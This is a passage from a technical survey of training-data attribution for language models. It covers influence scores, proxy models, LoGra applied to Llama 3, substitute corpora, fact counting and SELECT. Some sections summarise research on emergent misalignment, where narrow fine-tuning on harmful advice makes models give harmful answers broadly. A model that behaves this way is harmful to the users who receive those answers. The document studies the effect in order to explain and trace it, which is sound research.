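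Toxic language may also be an unusually easy case. Much of it is obvious from the words alone, so very different models could agree on it. Matlin and colleagues note that the experiment doesn't show whether influence scores beat a lightweight classifier for individual tokens once the compute they require is taken into account. They add that every model trained on the same selected tokens in the same corpus, so the experiment can't show whether the pattern behind the selection would hold in other data.

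### Borrowed scores for fine-tuning data

Finding the most damaging examples is harder when all of them are harmful. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) studied this in emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. After training on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, OLMo 3 7B gave harmful answers to about 45% of test prompts. Removing the 20% of examples ranked most influential by OLMo's own scores lowered this to about 40%. Removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%, and removing a random 20% had almost no effect.

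The researchers repeated the test on OLMo with scores from two Qwen models and a Llama model of similar size. These scores generally produced a smaller gap between the two removals than OLMo's own scores did. Experiments on Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. Models from the same family or of similar size were not reliably good sources of scores.

The rankings agreed even less. On a dataset of bad car advice, the rank correlation between most pairs of models was 0.3 to 0.6, and on the career and education datasets it was sometimes negative. Two runs of the same model with different random seeds had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, so noise explains only part of the disagreement. The models were fine-tuned on the same data but pretrained on different data, which makes this test harder than the one with ResNets.

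Using models from the same family seems to have helped more in the abstention experiments. Luo and colleagues compared the 1,600 highest-ranked and 1,600 lowest-ranked examples from each of four models and found the most overlap between models of the same family, particularly the OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Rewriting examples chosen with the smaller OLMo model was also useful for larger models, though the size of the effect varied.

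### Which explanations a proxy supports

The evidence for proxies is strongest for predicting the effect of a large change in the data, such as adding scientific papers or removing a category of web page. Proxies also work for selecting training data. Khaddaj and colleagues used proxies with 125 million parameters or more to choose pretraining data for a 760-million-parameter model from a pool of 160 billion tokens. Every proxy did much better than random selection on LAMBADA and SQuAD, but the benefit began to shrink when the proxy used only a quarter of the target's compute. This fourfold difference is much smaller than the 175-fold difference at which the proxy's and target's losses still agreed.

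For the Moon's diameter, a proxy of similar design might show that astronomy reference pages matter more than forum posts, but it could not show that the target learned the figure from a particular page. A small proxy may also give more weight to pages that repeat the question's words, as the smaller models did in the experiments by Grosse and colleagues. Rankings already differ between random seeds, which makes them a poor basis for deciding which authors get paid, and a proxy adds further disagreement.

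Outsiders also need the training data. Zhang and colleagues argue that attribution, as they define it, fails without it. Developers have the data and can choose a proxy with the same design as the target. At the speed Coalson and colleagues achieved, scoring a trillion tokens with Pythia-160M would take about 7,500 hours on one H100, or a little over three days on a hundred. Many laboratories could afford that. But the largest target in Coalson and colleagues' proxy comparison had about a billion parameters, and nobody knows whether scores from such a small model would still be useful for a target hundreds of times larger.

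## Scoring documents from another corpus: Llama 3 and OpenWebText

A proxy model doesn't help someone who lacks the training data. Anyone can download the parameters of Llama 3, a family of language models from Meta, but Meta has not released the 15 trillion tokens it trained them on. In *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) scored documents for one of these models anyway. They wanted a practical way to credit and pay the people whose writing trains language models. Their method, LoGra, scores documents with much less computation. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2025.

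### Why OpenWebText

The documents came from OpenWebText. Choe and colleagues took a random subset of one billion tokens and scored it for three models, including Llama3-8B-Instruct. They preferred OpenWebText to C4 because they considered its text better, and to WikiText because it is more varied. They also expected it to overlap with what the models had trained on:

| Model | Reason to expect an overlap |
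|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) | It trained on WebText, which OpenAI had collected by the same procedure |
| Pythia-1.4B | It trained on the Pile, which includes an extended version of OpenWebText |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | The researchers suppose that most of OpenWebText is somewhere in the 15 trillion tokens |

It is plausible that Llama 3 was trained on the documents in the OpenWebText subset, but this is a guess. If it is right, the subset is a sample of the real training data, containing about one token in every 15,000. If 250 documents in the full set caused some behaviour, a random sample as small as this subset would have less than a 2% chance of including any of them. If the guess is wrong, the subset is a substitute dataset. It is also possible that some of the pages were in the training data and others were not, and nobody outside Meta can tell which.

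After the general pretraining, Meta trained the Instruct version to follow instructions, and web pages do not represent that stage either. Choe and colleagues asked the model for things like a comic strip and a tweet, and the later training is probably a big reason it produced them.

### How LoGra compresses a gradient

TRAK and similar methods compress gradients by random projection, but the projection matrix can be far larger than the gradient. Choe and colleagues calculate that compressing a gradient of 8 billion entries to about 4,000 would take a 128-terabyte matrix.

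LoGra avoids this by never building the full gradient. Like EK-FAC, it exploits the fact that a layer's gradient for one token is a product of the layer's inputs, x, and the gradients at its outputs, d. LoGra compresses these two lists separately, multiplies the results and adds them up over the tokens:

compressed gradient = Σ(tokens) (P₁x)(P₂d)ᵀ

P₁ and P₂ are small random matrices. Suppose x is (1, 2) and d is (3, 1), so the full gradient has four entries, 3, 1, 6 and 2. Let P₁ add the two entries of x, which gives 3, and let P₂ subtract the second entry of d from the first, which gives 2. The product of these results is 6. Applying both operations to the full gradient gives 3 − 1 + 6 − 2, which is also 6.

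For Llama 3, Choe and colleagues compressed each list to 64 numbers, so each layer's compressed gradient has 4,096 entries. For the example layer used to explain EK-FAC, with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the two small matrices have 1.3 million entries in total, while a single projection matrix that did the same job would have 275 billion. The curvature matrix also becomes small enough to estimate directly from the compressed gradients, without EK-FAC's factoring.

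On one A100 graphics processor, LoGra stored gradients at 4,696 tokens per second, so a billion tokens would take about 59 hours. The stored gradients took up 3.5 terabytes. LoGra could then score about 79,000 query-document pairs per second, compared with 12.2 for EK-FAC, which is the paper's headline speedup of almost 6,500 times. Choe and colleagues estimate that EK-FAC would need 11,300 hours for 256 queries. LoGra would do the same scoring in under two hours once the gradients were stored.

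Much of the gain comes from handling 256 queries at once. When LoGra handled four at a time, as the EK-FAC run did, it was about 130 times as fast as EK-FAC. The EK-FAC run also seems to have lacked the compression that let Grosse and colleagues score hundreds of queries together, so the gain over their version would be smaller. Even so, a university group could use LoGra to process a billion tokens. Meta would need about 50 petabytes of storage and 890,000 A100-hours to process all 15 trillion tokens this way.

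### What supports the Llama results

Choe and colleagues tested LoGra by retraining three small models whose training data they had: a simple network that classified pictures of clothing, a ResNet-9 that classified photographs, and GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. In one test, they deleted the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and checked how much its predictions got worse. In the other, they measured the linear datamodeling score. LoGra did slightly worse than EK-FAC and clearly better than the other methods.

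These are good tests of the method on real training data, but the Llama run differed from them. It stored a quarter as many numbers per layer, even though the model was much larger. It also divided each document's influence by a measure of the document's influence on itself, because the ordinary score kept ranking outliers with large gradients at the top. Like TrackStar's scaling, this makes the score useful only for ranking. The most important difference is that the small models had trained on the documents they were tested with.

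For Llama 3 itself, the 2024 preprint gives only examples. Asked to pitch a new product, the model invented DreamWeaver, a device for shaping dreams. The top-scoring document was an article about a scientist who studies how to induce lucid dreams. For a question about whether aliens exist, it was a passage about how the astronomer Jill Tarter disagreed with Stephen Hawking over alien invasion. For the comic strip, it was fan fiction that opens with characters chatting over morning coffee.

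Other results made no sense to a reader. For a tweet about environmental damage, the top document advertised a safe-driving competition in Seattle. Pythia-1.4B produced more failures than the other two models. One of its answers ended in a garbled web address, and two of the top three documents for that answer were mostly image addresses.

Choe and colleagues suggest three explanations for such failures. An incoherent answer may have an uninformative gradient, the billion tokens may contain nothing relevant, or the documents may help the model in ways that people can't see. All three are possible, but the last makes the examples very weak evidence. If a document that resembles the answer counts as a success, and one that doesn't can be explained by hidden influence, no result could show that the scores are wrong.

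The examples also don't show that overlap with the training data mattered. Llama 3's results looked much better than Pythia's, even though only Pythia's overlap with OpenWebText is documented. Choe and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the quality of the models, but that means sensible-looking results don't indicate that a model was trained on the documents.

### What a score means for a document the model never saw

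The influence function can also score a document that was not in the training set. Let J be the average loss over the n real training documents, and suppose training has reached the minimum of J. Adding any document z with a small weight ε moves the minimum to where ∇J + ε∇L(z) = 0. Differentiating this equation at ε = 0 gives the same shift as before, −H⁻¹∇L(z) per unit of ε, and therefore the same influence score.

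Papers usually start from a document in the training set, as *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) does, and let ε raise or lower its weight. But no step depends on where z came from. What differs is the weight that the document starts with, and so which changes make sense:

| | Document in the training set | Document outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 1/n | 0 |
| ε = −1/n | Removes the document | Gives it a negative weight, which matches no ordinary training run |
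| ε = +1/n | Adds a second copy | Adds a first copy |

A document's score is an estimate of what it contributed only if the document was in the training data and so could have been removed. Otherwise, the score is an estimate of what adding the document would do. For example, a high score for an unseen page about the Moon means that training on the page would make "3,475 kilometres" more likely, but the page can't be why Llama 3 already gives that answer.

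A document's gradient depends only on its text and the model, so two identical pages get identical scores, even if Meta trained on one and never collected the other. This is the best argument for substitute datasets, since a page that closely resembles the training page that caused a behaviour should have a similar gradient and a similar score. For the same reason, a score can't show that a model trained on a particular page.

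Some unseen pages might score highly because the model has not learned their content. A clear explanation of something the model has only partly learned could raise the probability of its answer a lot, and so could outrank pages like the ones it learned from. A good candidate for future training may therefore look like a past cause, which is the reverse of the mistake that Matlin and colleagues warn about.

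The method has some support when the question is about future training. Xu, van der Maaten and Hannun (2020), in *Data Appraisal Without Data Sharing*, used it to help a model's owner decide which datasets to buy. They call the score "forward influence" because they compute it for data the model has not yet trained on. In a test with handwritten digits, they added different amounts of wrong labels to candidate datasets, predicted the value of each dataset and then retrained the model with it. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual improvements.

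This was an easy case. The models were logistic regressions, for which the formula's assumptions hold, and the candidates were whole datasets that differed in quality by design. Xu and colleagues could also compute the curvature from the original training set, which nobody outside Meta has for Llama 3.

### Curvature from the wrong data

Estimating the curvature matrix from substitute documents adds a second error to the one introduced by scoring them. Choe and colleagues' published code estimates the matrix from the same documents it scores, which for Llama 3 were OpenWebText pages.

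The wrong curvature can reverse a ranking. Let the query's gradient be (1, 1), document A's (4, 1) and document B's (1, 2). Suppose the real training data give a curvature of 10 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, while the substitute gives 1 and 10:

| | Score for A | Score for B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real curvature (10, 1) | 4/10 + 1/1 = 1.4 | 1/10 + 2/1 = 2.1 | B |
| Substitute curvature (1, 10) | 4/1 + 1/10 = 4.1 | 1/1 + 2/10 = 1.2 | A |

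The first parameter might matter mostly for computer code. If the real training set is full of code, changing that parameter would raise the loss on many documents, so A's strong pull on it barely changes it. With a substitute that contains hardly any code, the parameter appears easy to change, and A's estimated influence is far too high.

Including some real data would not necessarily fix the problem. Curvature is an average over documents, so half real and half substitute data would give 5.5 for both parameters, and A would still rank above B. In this example, real data would have to make up more than 81% of the mixture for B to rank above A. Damping doesn't help either. Choe and colleagues set it to a tenth of the average curvature, which would be 0.55 here, and adding that to every value leaves both rankings unchanged.

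The example is deliberately extreme, and nobody seems to have measured how large the error is for Llama 3. The error would be smaller if OpenWebText used the model's parameters in roughly the same proportions as the real data. English web pages probably meet this condition for ordinary English prose, but less well for code, mathematics or other languages.

A developer could remove this error without releasing any documents by computing the curvature on the real data and sharing only the curvature. A scheme by Xu and colleagues keeps everything private except the final score. The model's owner computes the curvature once and encrypts it, the data's owner encrypts the candidate documents, and a joint computation produces the score. Xu and colleagues tested this on small classifiers, and it would take far more computation for a model with 8 billion parameters.

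### Whether this is still attribution

Zhang and colleagues object to the idea of attribution without the training data. They define an attribution method as a function that takes a query, a training set and a model, and returns one number for each training document. If the training set is missing, the function has nothing to assign numbers to. They point out that the more usual task in that situation is membership inference, or trying to work out from a model's behaviour whether a given document was in its training data.

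They also hope the problem will shrink as laws force developers to be more open. They cite two bills in the US Congress and the European Union's AI Act, though the Act requires only a summary of the training data.

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, offer a partial reply. They consider someone who has a finished model but cannot rerun its training or see any intermediate versions. Such a person, they argue, has no way to go back in time and measure what each document contributed. But it is still possible to measure how sensitive the finished model is to a document, by training it further:

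1. Continue training the finished model on the full training set.
2. Start again from the finished model and continue training without one document.
3. Subtract the query's loss after the first run from its loss after the second.
4. Repeat with the data in different random orders and take the average.

The first run is needed because most neural networks have not fully converged, so further training changes them even when no data is left out.

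Wei and colleagues compared this measure with eight gradient-based methods. They used small networks on four tabular datasets (concrete strength, building energy efficiency, credit risk and income), a ResNet-9 on photographs, and BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. For each dataset, they left out 50 or 100 training examples, one at a time, and repeated the further training with 100 random orders. The project took roughly 3,000 GPU hours.

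On the tabular data, dot products of gradients agreed well with the first stages of further training, but agreed less as training continued. This is expected because the first few steps move the parameters roughly along the gradients. Influence functions that corrected for curvature lost less agreement over time, but never agreed as closely as the simpler method did at its best. Every method agreed much less on photographs and film reviews. For the reviews, the same two training phrases had the most effect on almost every test sentence, and most other phrases had almost none.

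The researchers also retrained networks from scratch on the concrete and energy data, leaving out one example at a time. The gradient-based scores barely correlated with the results. Sensitivity and contribution can therefore differ even when the training set is complete. As with the tail-patch test, this is especially likely for facts the model already predicts confidently.

They assume access to the training set in all their experiments, so they don't test a substitute dataset. They say they see "no obstacle" to measuring sensitivity to new documents in the same way. But someone without Meta's data would have to continue training Llama 3 on something else, such as OpenWebText. The model would drift towards that text, and they would then be measuring a somewhat different model.

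Zhang and colleagues are right that a score for an unseen page does not measure a contribution. Sensitivity is still a coherent thing to measure, and it may be what someone choosing new training data wants to know. But it is a poor basis for the payments that Choe and colleagues had in mind, because someone whose page Meta never used could receive as much as someone whose identical page it did use.

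### Support and resemblance

Choe and colleagues judged the Llama results by whether the top documents resembled the model's answers. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) used documents whose contents they controlled and found that resemblance is a weak test even of whether a document supports an answer.

They generated 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about invented people, places and things, and continued training nine models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on them. They then asked the models short questions about the articles and tried to trace each answer to its source. To make this harder, they wrote "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic, style and much of its wording but delete or change the facts needed for the answer. They also disguised some questions, for example by placing them in a role-play or surrounding them with irrelevant text.

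The table gives the percentage of cases in which a correct source appeared in the top ten, averaged over the nine models. The text searches include eleven methods, and the figure uses whichever did best for each model and type of question:

| Type of question | Best text search | Text search plus internal signals | Trained scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Words replaced with unrelated ones | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
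| Role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |

The method in the middle column compares the model's internal response to each document with the words of its answer, and combines this with a text search. The trained scorer is a small network that learns to match answers with their sources, using anti-documents as examples of what to reject. It did best throughout, but it learned from answers whose sources the researchers already knew, and nobody outside Meta has such examples for Llama 3's pretraining data.

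None of the eleven searches uses gradients, so the results don't show whether LoGra would confuse articles with anti-documents. The benchmark also tests whether a document supports an answer more than whether it caused the answer. The models seem to have trained on the anti-documents too, so if a model repeated an altered fact, the anti-document would be the real source, but the benchmark would still count returning it as a mistake. The researchers caution that a high rank doesn't prove that a document caused an answer.

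A substitute dataset is likely to contain many natural anti-documents, which are pages on the right topic without the particular detail. The article on lucid dreams may be one. Like the DreamWeaver pitch, it is about controlling dreams, but no headset or similar product appears in the published extract. A reader can easily mistake the shared subject for evidence that the article was a source for the pitch.

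### Comparing a real corpus with a substitute

The most direct test of a substitute would be to take a model with public training data, run the same queries over the real corpus and the substitute, and see whether the explanations match. There seems to be no published study designed to do this.

Chang and colleagues came close to testing whether a particular answer would get the same explanation from two different collections. They scored both C4 and a collection of single Wikipedia sentences, and the relative strengths of BM25 and TrackStar were the same on both. But they included the Wikipedia sentences because these stated facts, and they did not set out to compare the explanations for individual answers.

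Another way to check a substitute is to train on the documents it yields. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did this for emergent misalignment, the general bad behaviour that bad career advice produced in OLMo. They studied Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, whose pretraining data are not public, so they searched a million web documents from an open corpus. They found internal features that could switch the bad behaviour on, then ranked the documents by how strongly each one activated those features, rather than by influence scores.

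Fine-tuning on the top documents did not reliably produce the behaviour, even though they looked like a convincing explanation for it, with recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model generated from the same content did reliably produce it. The web documents may still have contributed during pretraining, where a model sees them among trillions of other tokens. Nobody appears to have run a similar test on the documents that LoGra found for Llama 3.

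A full comparison could also separate the two errors described above, by varying the documents and the curvature independently:

| | Curvature from the real data | Curvature from the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| **Real documents** | The standard method | Shows the effect of the wrong curvature |
| **Substitute documents** | Shows the effect of the wrong documents | What an outsider can do |

OLMo 7B would be a natural choice because its pretraining corpus is public. At the speed Choe and colleagues reported, storing gradients for a billion tokens from each corpus would take about five days on a single A100.

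## Counting facts in public corpora to explain what models know

Researchers have compared how often facts appear in different corpora, although nobody seems to have compared the influential documents from a real corpus and a substitute. A model may know one fact and not another simply because more documents mentioned the first, an explanation that doesn't require influence scores. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) tested this explanation on corpora of hundreds of gigabytes, and later researchers have followed its method.

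### How to count a fact

Take the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", with the answer Florence. The method has three steps:

1. Run an entity linker over the corpus. This is software that recognises names and matches each one to a database entry, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as the same person.
2. Run it over the question and its accepted answers, and pick one name from each.
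3. Count the documents that contain both names.

Kandpal and colleagues did this for the Pile, the English part of ROOTS (a multilingual corpus), C4, OpenWebText and Wikipedia. Processing the 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on one machine with 128 processor cores.

A document can contain both names without stating the fact. The researchers read one document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained the answer and another 27% contained some relevant information. If these shares are similar for common and rare facts, the documents that don't state the fact inflate every count by a similar factor and do little harm.

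The method suits answers that are names. It would work less well for the Moon's diameter, because pages may give it as 3,475 kilometres, 2,159 miles or about a quarter of the Earth's.

### Accuracy rises with the count

Kandpal and colleagues tested the GPT-Neo models, trained on the Pile, and the BLOOM models, trained on ROOTS. On questions from TriviaQA, the largest BLOOM model (176 billion parameters) got 25% right when about 10 training documents mentioned both the question's subject and its answer, and over 55% when about 10,000 did, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents. All the models followed the same pattern.

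These figures are averages over large groups of questions. They help explain why a model answers questions about capital cities more accurately than questions about minor poets' birthplaces, but not why it gets a particular birthplace right.

The difficulty of questions about rare facts doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because people who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents. Fame alone doesn't explain it either, because counting only one of the two names also predicted accuracy overall, but not among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents.

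To test causation, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4. They then took 100 TriviaQA questions from each tenfold range of counts, deleted every document that contained both names for any of these questions, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many documents. Both models did badly on questions with few, so the deletion could not lower accuracy much there.

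This is good evidence that the deleted documents mattered as a group. But the deletion removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps. Kandpal and colleagues tried to allow for this by looking only at the questions they had targeted, but shorter training would hurt those questions too. A comparison with untouched questions would have separated the two effects. Deleting whole documents also removes other information about the same people and places, which may partly explain why the drop was so clear, while most facts in the Copenhagen experiments survived the deletion of individual sentences. And because every count went to zero, the experiment doesn't show what cutting a count from 10,000 to 1,000 would do.

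### Different corpora give similar counts

Kandpal and colleagues also compared the counts for TriviaQA questions across the five corpora. The rank correlations were:

| | The Pile | C4 | OpenWebText | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ROOTS** | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| **The Pile** | | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| **C4** | | | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| **OpenWebText** | | | | 0.91 |

They found this discouraging, because it suggests that adding more varied sources would do little to help models learn rare facts. But it is also probably the best evidence that one corpus can substitute for another, which is useful to anyone who lacks a model's training data.

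A rough calculation shows how good. Suppose the counts in each corpus, on a logarithmic scale, have a standard deviation of one factor of ten. After adjusting for the sizes of the corpora, the typical gap between two counts of the same fact is:

typical gap (in factors of ten) = √(2(1 − correlation))

Substituting one corpus for another works well here largely because accuracy rises slowly with the count, by ten points for each tenfold increase. At a correlation of 0.95, the base-10 logarithms of the two counts typically differ by 0.32, which is a factor of about 2 in the counts themselves, so using the wrong corpus would shift the expected accuracy by only about three points. At a correlation of 0.87, the counts differ by a factor of about 3 and the shift is five points.

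The correlations probably overstate the agreement between the corpora somewhat. The same entity linker processed all five, so its mistakes recur in each, and some of the corpora overlap, as the Pile and OpenWebText do. Most TriviaQA questions concern facts with 100 to 100,000 relevant documents, so the correlations mainly describe fairly common knowledge.

Image datasets show a similar but weaker pattern. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted 4,029 concepts, such as animals and activities, in collections of captioned pictures. The concept counts of four of these collections had pairwise correlations of 0.63 to 0.97, and the researchers attribute the agreement to the collections' common source, the internet. The lowest correlation was between LAION-400M, a large and noisy web collection, and CC-3M, whose makers had removed proper names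 from the captions. Strict filtering may partly explain this low correlation.

### Why counts carry over and documents don't

Suppose 10,000 web pages state a fact and two developers each collect a random 1% of the web. Each corpus will contain about 100 of those pages, give or take 10, but on average the two will share only one. Their counts will be close even though almost all their documents are different.

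If only ten pages state a fact, each corpus will probably contain none of them, and the counts are as unreliable as a search for a particular page. Counts, like samples, are therefore suited to causes that are spread widely across the training data. If 250 unusual documents in a private corpus changed a model's behaviour, a public corpus might contain no sign of them.

A fact's count in a substitute corpus is only evidence of how often the fact appears in the secret corpus. Like the scores for unseen pages, the count is not itself a cause, and outsiders can't run the deletion experiment on the secret corpus.

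### Counts for models with secret data

OpenAI has not released GPT-3's training data, so Kandpal and colleagues substituted counts from OpenWebText, whose collection method resembles the one reported for GPT-3's data, and scaled them up to the size of GPT-3's corpus. GPT-3's accuracy rose with these counts too, but the researchers put the results in an appendix and warned that the counts might be inaccurate. Multiplying every count by the same number shifts the curve along a logarithmic axis without changing its shape, so the match supports the relative counts but not the absolute ones.

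*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses counts from OLMo-2's public corpus to decide when a model should look something up in Wikipedia. The model does so when the names in a question are rare in the corpus, or when its draft answer links two names that never appear within 1,000 tokens of each other there. On two sets of multi-step questions, this beat the best alternative by 5 to 12 percentage points for OLMo-2 models, and by 3 to 14 points for Llama 3, Qwen2.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-chat, whose training data are secret.

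The researchers attribute the gains to overlap between web corpora, but the counts may also be working partly as a fact-check. If two names never appear together in four trillion tokens, a claim that connects them is probably false, whatever the model trained on. If the counts do work this way, the gains are weaker evidence of what the secret corpora contain.

### Estimating frequencies from inside a model

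In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead tried to recover the counts from the model.

Inside a language model, each token has a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. For the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the list for "Miles Davis" at a middle layer and o the final list from which the model predicts "trumpet". The computation between them is complicated, but for some relations a simple formula approximates it for nearly every case:

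o ≈ Ws + b

The researchers estimated W and b from eight examples of each relation. They then used the formula to edit s so that the model would give another answer, such as "guitar", and measured how often this worked.

The success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often the two names in a relation appeared together in training. It was typically above 90% once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. This held early in training as well as late.

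Merullo and colleagues then reversed the inference. They fitted a statistical model that predicts counts from these measurements on OLMo-7B, applied it to GPT-J as if GPT-J's data were secret, and repeated the test in the other direction. OLMo trained on a corpus called Dolma and GPT-J on the Pile. The table gives the percentage of predictions within a factor of ten of the true count:

| Count to predict | Fitted on → applied to | From the linear formula | From the model's confidence and accuracy | Guessing the average |
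|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | OLMo → GPT-J | 65 | 42 | 31 |
| Answer alone | GPT-J → OLMo | 49 | 41 | 41 |
| Both names together | OLMo → GPT-J | 76 | 66 | 57 |
| Both names together | GPT-J → OLMo | 68 | 60 | 67 |

The first row is a success. But Merullo and colleagues describe the results for both names together as barely better than the baseline, and that was the count that mattered most in the work on TriviaQA. Individual estimates can also be far off. Princess Diana's name appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's data, but the method estimated 5,826 when it measured her as Prince William's mother and 131 when it measured her as Prince Harry's.

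This is too coarse to check most substitutes, since public corpora already differ from one another by much less than a factor of ten. It might show that a secret corpus lacks a whole subject, but that would require the model's parameters, a rough figure for the amount of training text, and a second model with public data to calibrate against.

### Facts with two versions

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used counts from public corpora to study 32 recent models, most with undisclosed training data. Its benchmark, ElephantBench, has 1,094 questions on which web sources disagree. For example, some give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. The researchers found the disagreements in web pages that a standard quality filter would reject, and checked both versions against independent sources. They told the models to give every version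 they knew.

The best model, Kimi-K3, gave both versions for 52.4% of questions. It failed completely, by giving neither version or adding a wrong one, on 2.4%. So the strongest models nearly always give at least one of the two versions, and they differ in how often they give both.

For each question, Pan and colleagues counted the pages that supported each version, leaving out those they had used to write the question. They then fitted:

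share of models = α + β₁ · (pages for the more common version) + β₂ · (pages for the less common version)

Both counts are on a logarithmic scale, in standard deviations. These are the estimated changes in percentage points when one count rises by one standard deviation and the other stays the same:

| Count that rises | Models giving both versions | Models giving one | Models failing |
|---|---|---|---|
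| More common version | −4.0 | +14.2 | −10.2 |
| Less common version | +15.1 | −15.4 | +0.3 |

Models seem more likely to know a fact at all when there are more pages for its more common version, and more likely to know both sides when there are more pages for the less common one. Pan and colleagues call their counts an "observational proxy" and present the results as associations, because any given model may have trained on a different mixture of data.

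That caution is justified, because each result averages over 32 models and so describes what models typically know. A count could predict that average well and still be wrong about any one model. Extra pages for the less common date may also predict complete answers without causing them. Models that gave both dates for Mother Teresa typically explained that 27 August was the day of her baptism, which they could have learned from a single article about the discrepancy. Such an article is more likely to exist when a disagreement has many pages on each side.

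### Where public counts should mislead

If the secret corpus has ten times as many documents on every subject as the public one, the ranking of facts by count stays the same. Public counts can mislead when the difference affects only some facts. If the developer licensed a newspaper archive, the model will know stories that are rare in the public corpus. The developer may also have filtered out pages about dangerous chemistry, so the model may know little about that subject despite its high public count.

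Repetition in the training data is harder to spot. Pan and colleagues note that developers often sample Wikipedia repeatedly, so a model may train on an article several times while a count includes it once. Wikipedia's counts also agree least with those of the other corpora, so repeating it would make the frequencies in the training data differ more from a typical web count.

Synthetic text causes a similar problem when a developer has a language model reword existing documents, because exact-match searches miss the reworded copies. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) therefore treats exact-match counts as a minimum. It adds that OLMo-2 models finish pretraining on a separate set of documents that the public index leaves out, so counts can be too low even for a model with open data.

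Recent events are the simplest case. A corpus from 2024 has no documents about a sports final played in 2025, but a newer model may know the result.

A zero can also mean that the software failed to recognise a name. For this reason Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with a count of zero, as did *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026), which counted names in the Pile. This makes sense when the model trained on the corpus being counted. With a substitute corpus, it would discard facts that the substitute lacks but the model may have learned elsewhere. Those facts are the most likely to show that the substitution has failed.

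## Datasets selected to reproduce a fine-tuned model

Researchers chose OpenWebText and the corpora used for counting as whole collections, because they probably resemble the secret data. A substitute dataset can also be built by selecting individual documents for their effect on the model. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, tried this for fine-tuned models whose parameters are public but whose data are not. Developers often release a model both before and after fine-tuning. Comparing the two versions shows how each parameter changed, but not which texts caused the changes.

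The researchers' method, SELECT, searches public text for a small set of documents that would move the base model closer to the final model. They then fine-tune the base model on those documents and compare its performance with that of the final model.

### How SELECT chooses documents

Let θ₀ be the parameters before fine-tuning and θ_f the parameters after it. Training on a document moves the parameters against the document's gradient, so a useful document is one with a high value of:

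match = −∇L(document) · (θ_f − θ₀)

This resembles the gradient products in earlier sections, but the whole change in the model takes the place of one query's gradient, and there is no correction for curvature. (The paper leaves out the minus sign, apparently by mistake.) The method has five steps:

1. **Label the public text with the final model.** If the model sorts news stories by topic, a Wikipedia passage has no correct answer attached, so the final model supplies one. Plain text needs no label when the task is to predict the next word.
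2. **Create intermediate models.** A document that helps at the start of training may not help later. Real intermediate versions are rarely public, so the researchers blend the two they have: θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ_f, for several values of α between 0 and 1. At each blend, they compare the document's gradient with the change that remains, θ_f − θ(α).
3. **Compute gradients for the last layer only.** This layer turns the model's internal state, h, into a probability for every possible next token. If p lists those probabilities and e has a 1 for the actual next token and 0 everywhere else, the gradient for one token is (p − e)hᵀ. There is no need to work backwards through the rest of the model.
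4. **Compress each gradient by random projection.** The last layer of GPT-2 medium has about 51 million parameters, which the researchers reduce to 4,096 numbers. Even 512 numbers gave better results than choosing text at random.
5. **Choose greedily.** Add one document at a time, always the one that does most to bring the combined effect of the set closer to the change in the model. The researchers usually stopped at 1,000.

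### Why the best matches make a poor set

Suppose fine-tuning moved two parameters from (0, 0) to (4, 4). The first parameter matters mostly for sports stories and the second for business stories. Three documents are available:

| Document | Moves the parameters by | Match with (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| A, a football report | (3, 2) | 20 |
| B, a near-copy of A | (3, 2) | 20 |
| C, a company report | (1, 2) | 12 |

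The two best matches are A and B, but together they move the parameters to (6, 4), which is too far in the first direction. A and C together reach the target of (4, 4) exactly. A greedy search finds this pair because it takes A first, which leaves (1, 2) to cover, and then takes C, which covers exactly that.

If r is the change that remains and u is the movement from a new document, then adding the document reduces the squared distance to the target by:

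gain = 2(u · r) − ‖u‖²

At the start, B would add 27 and C would add 19. After A is selected, B would add only 1 and C would add 5. GRASP's redundancy penalty, described earlier, works similarly.

The objective in Morris and colleagues' paper adds up the individual matches, which would favour A and B (40) over A and C (32). A greedy search for the highest sum would always return the top matches. In the experiments, SELECT gave very different results from the top matches, so the score it actually used must depend on the direction of the total or the distance remaining, as in this example.

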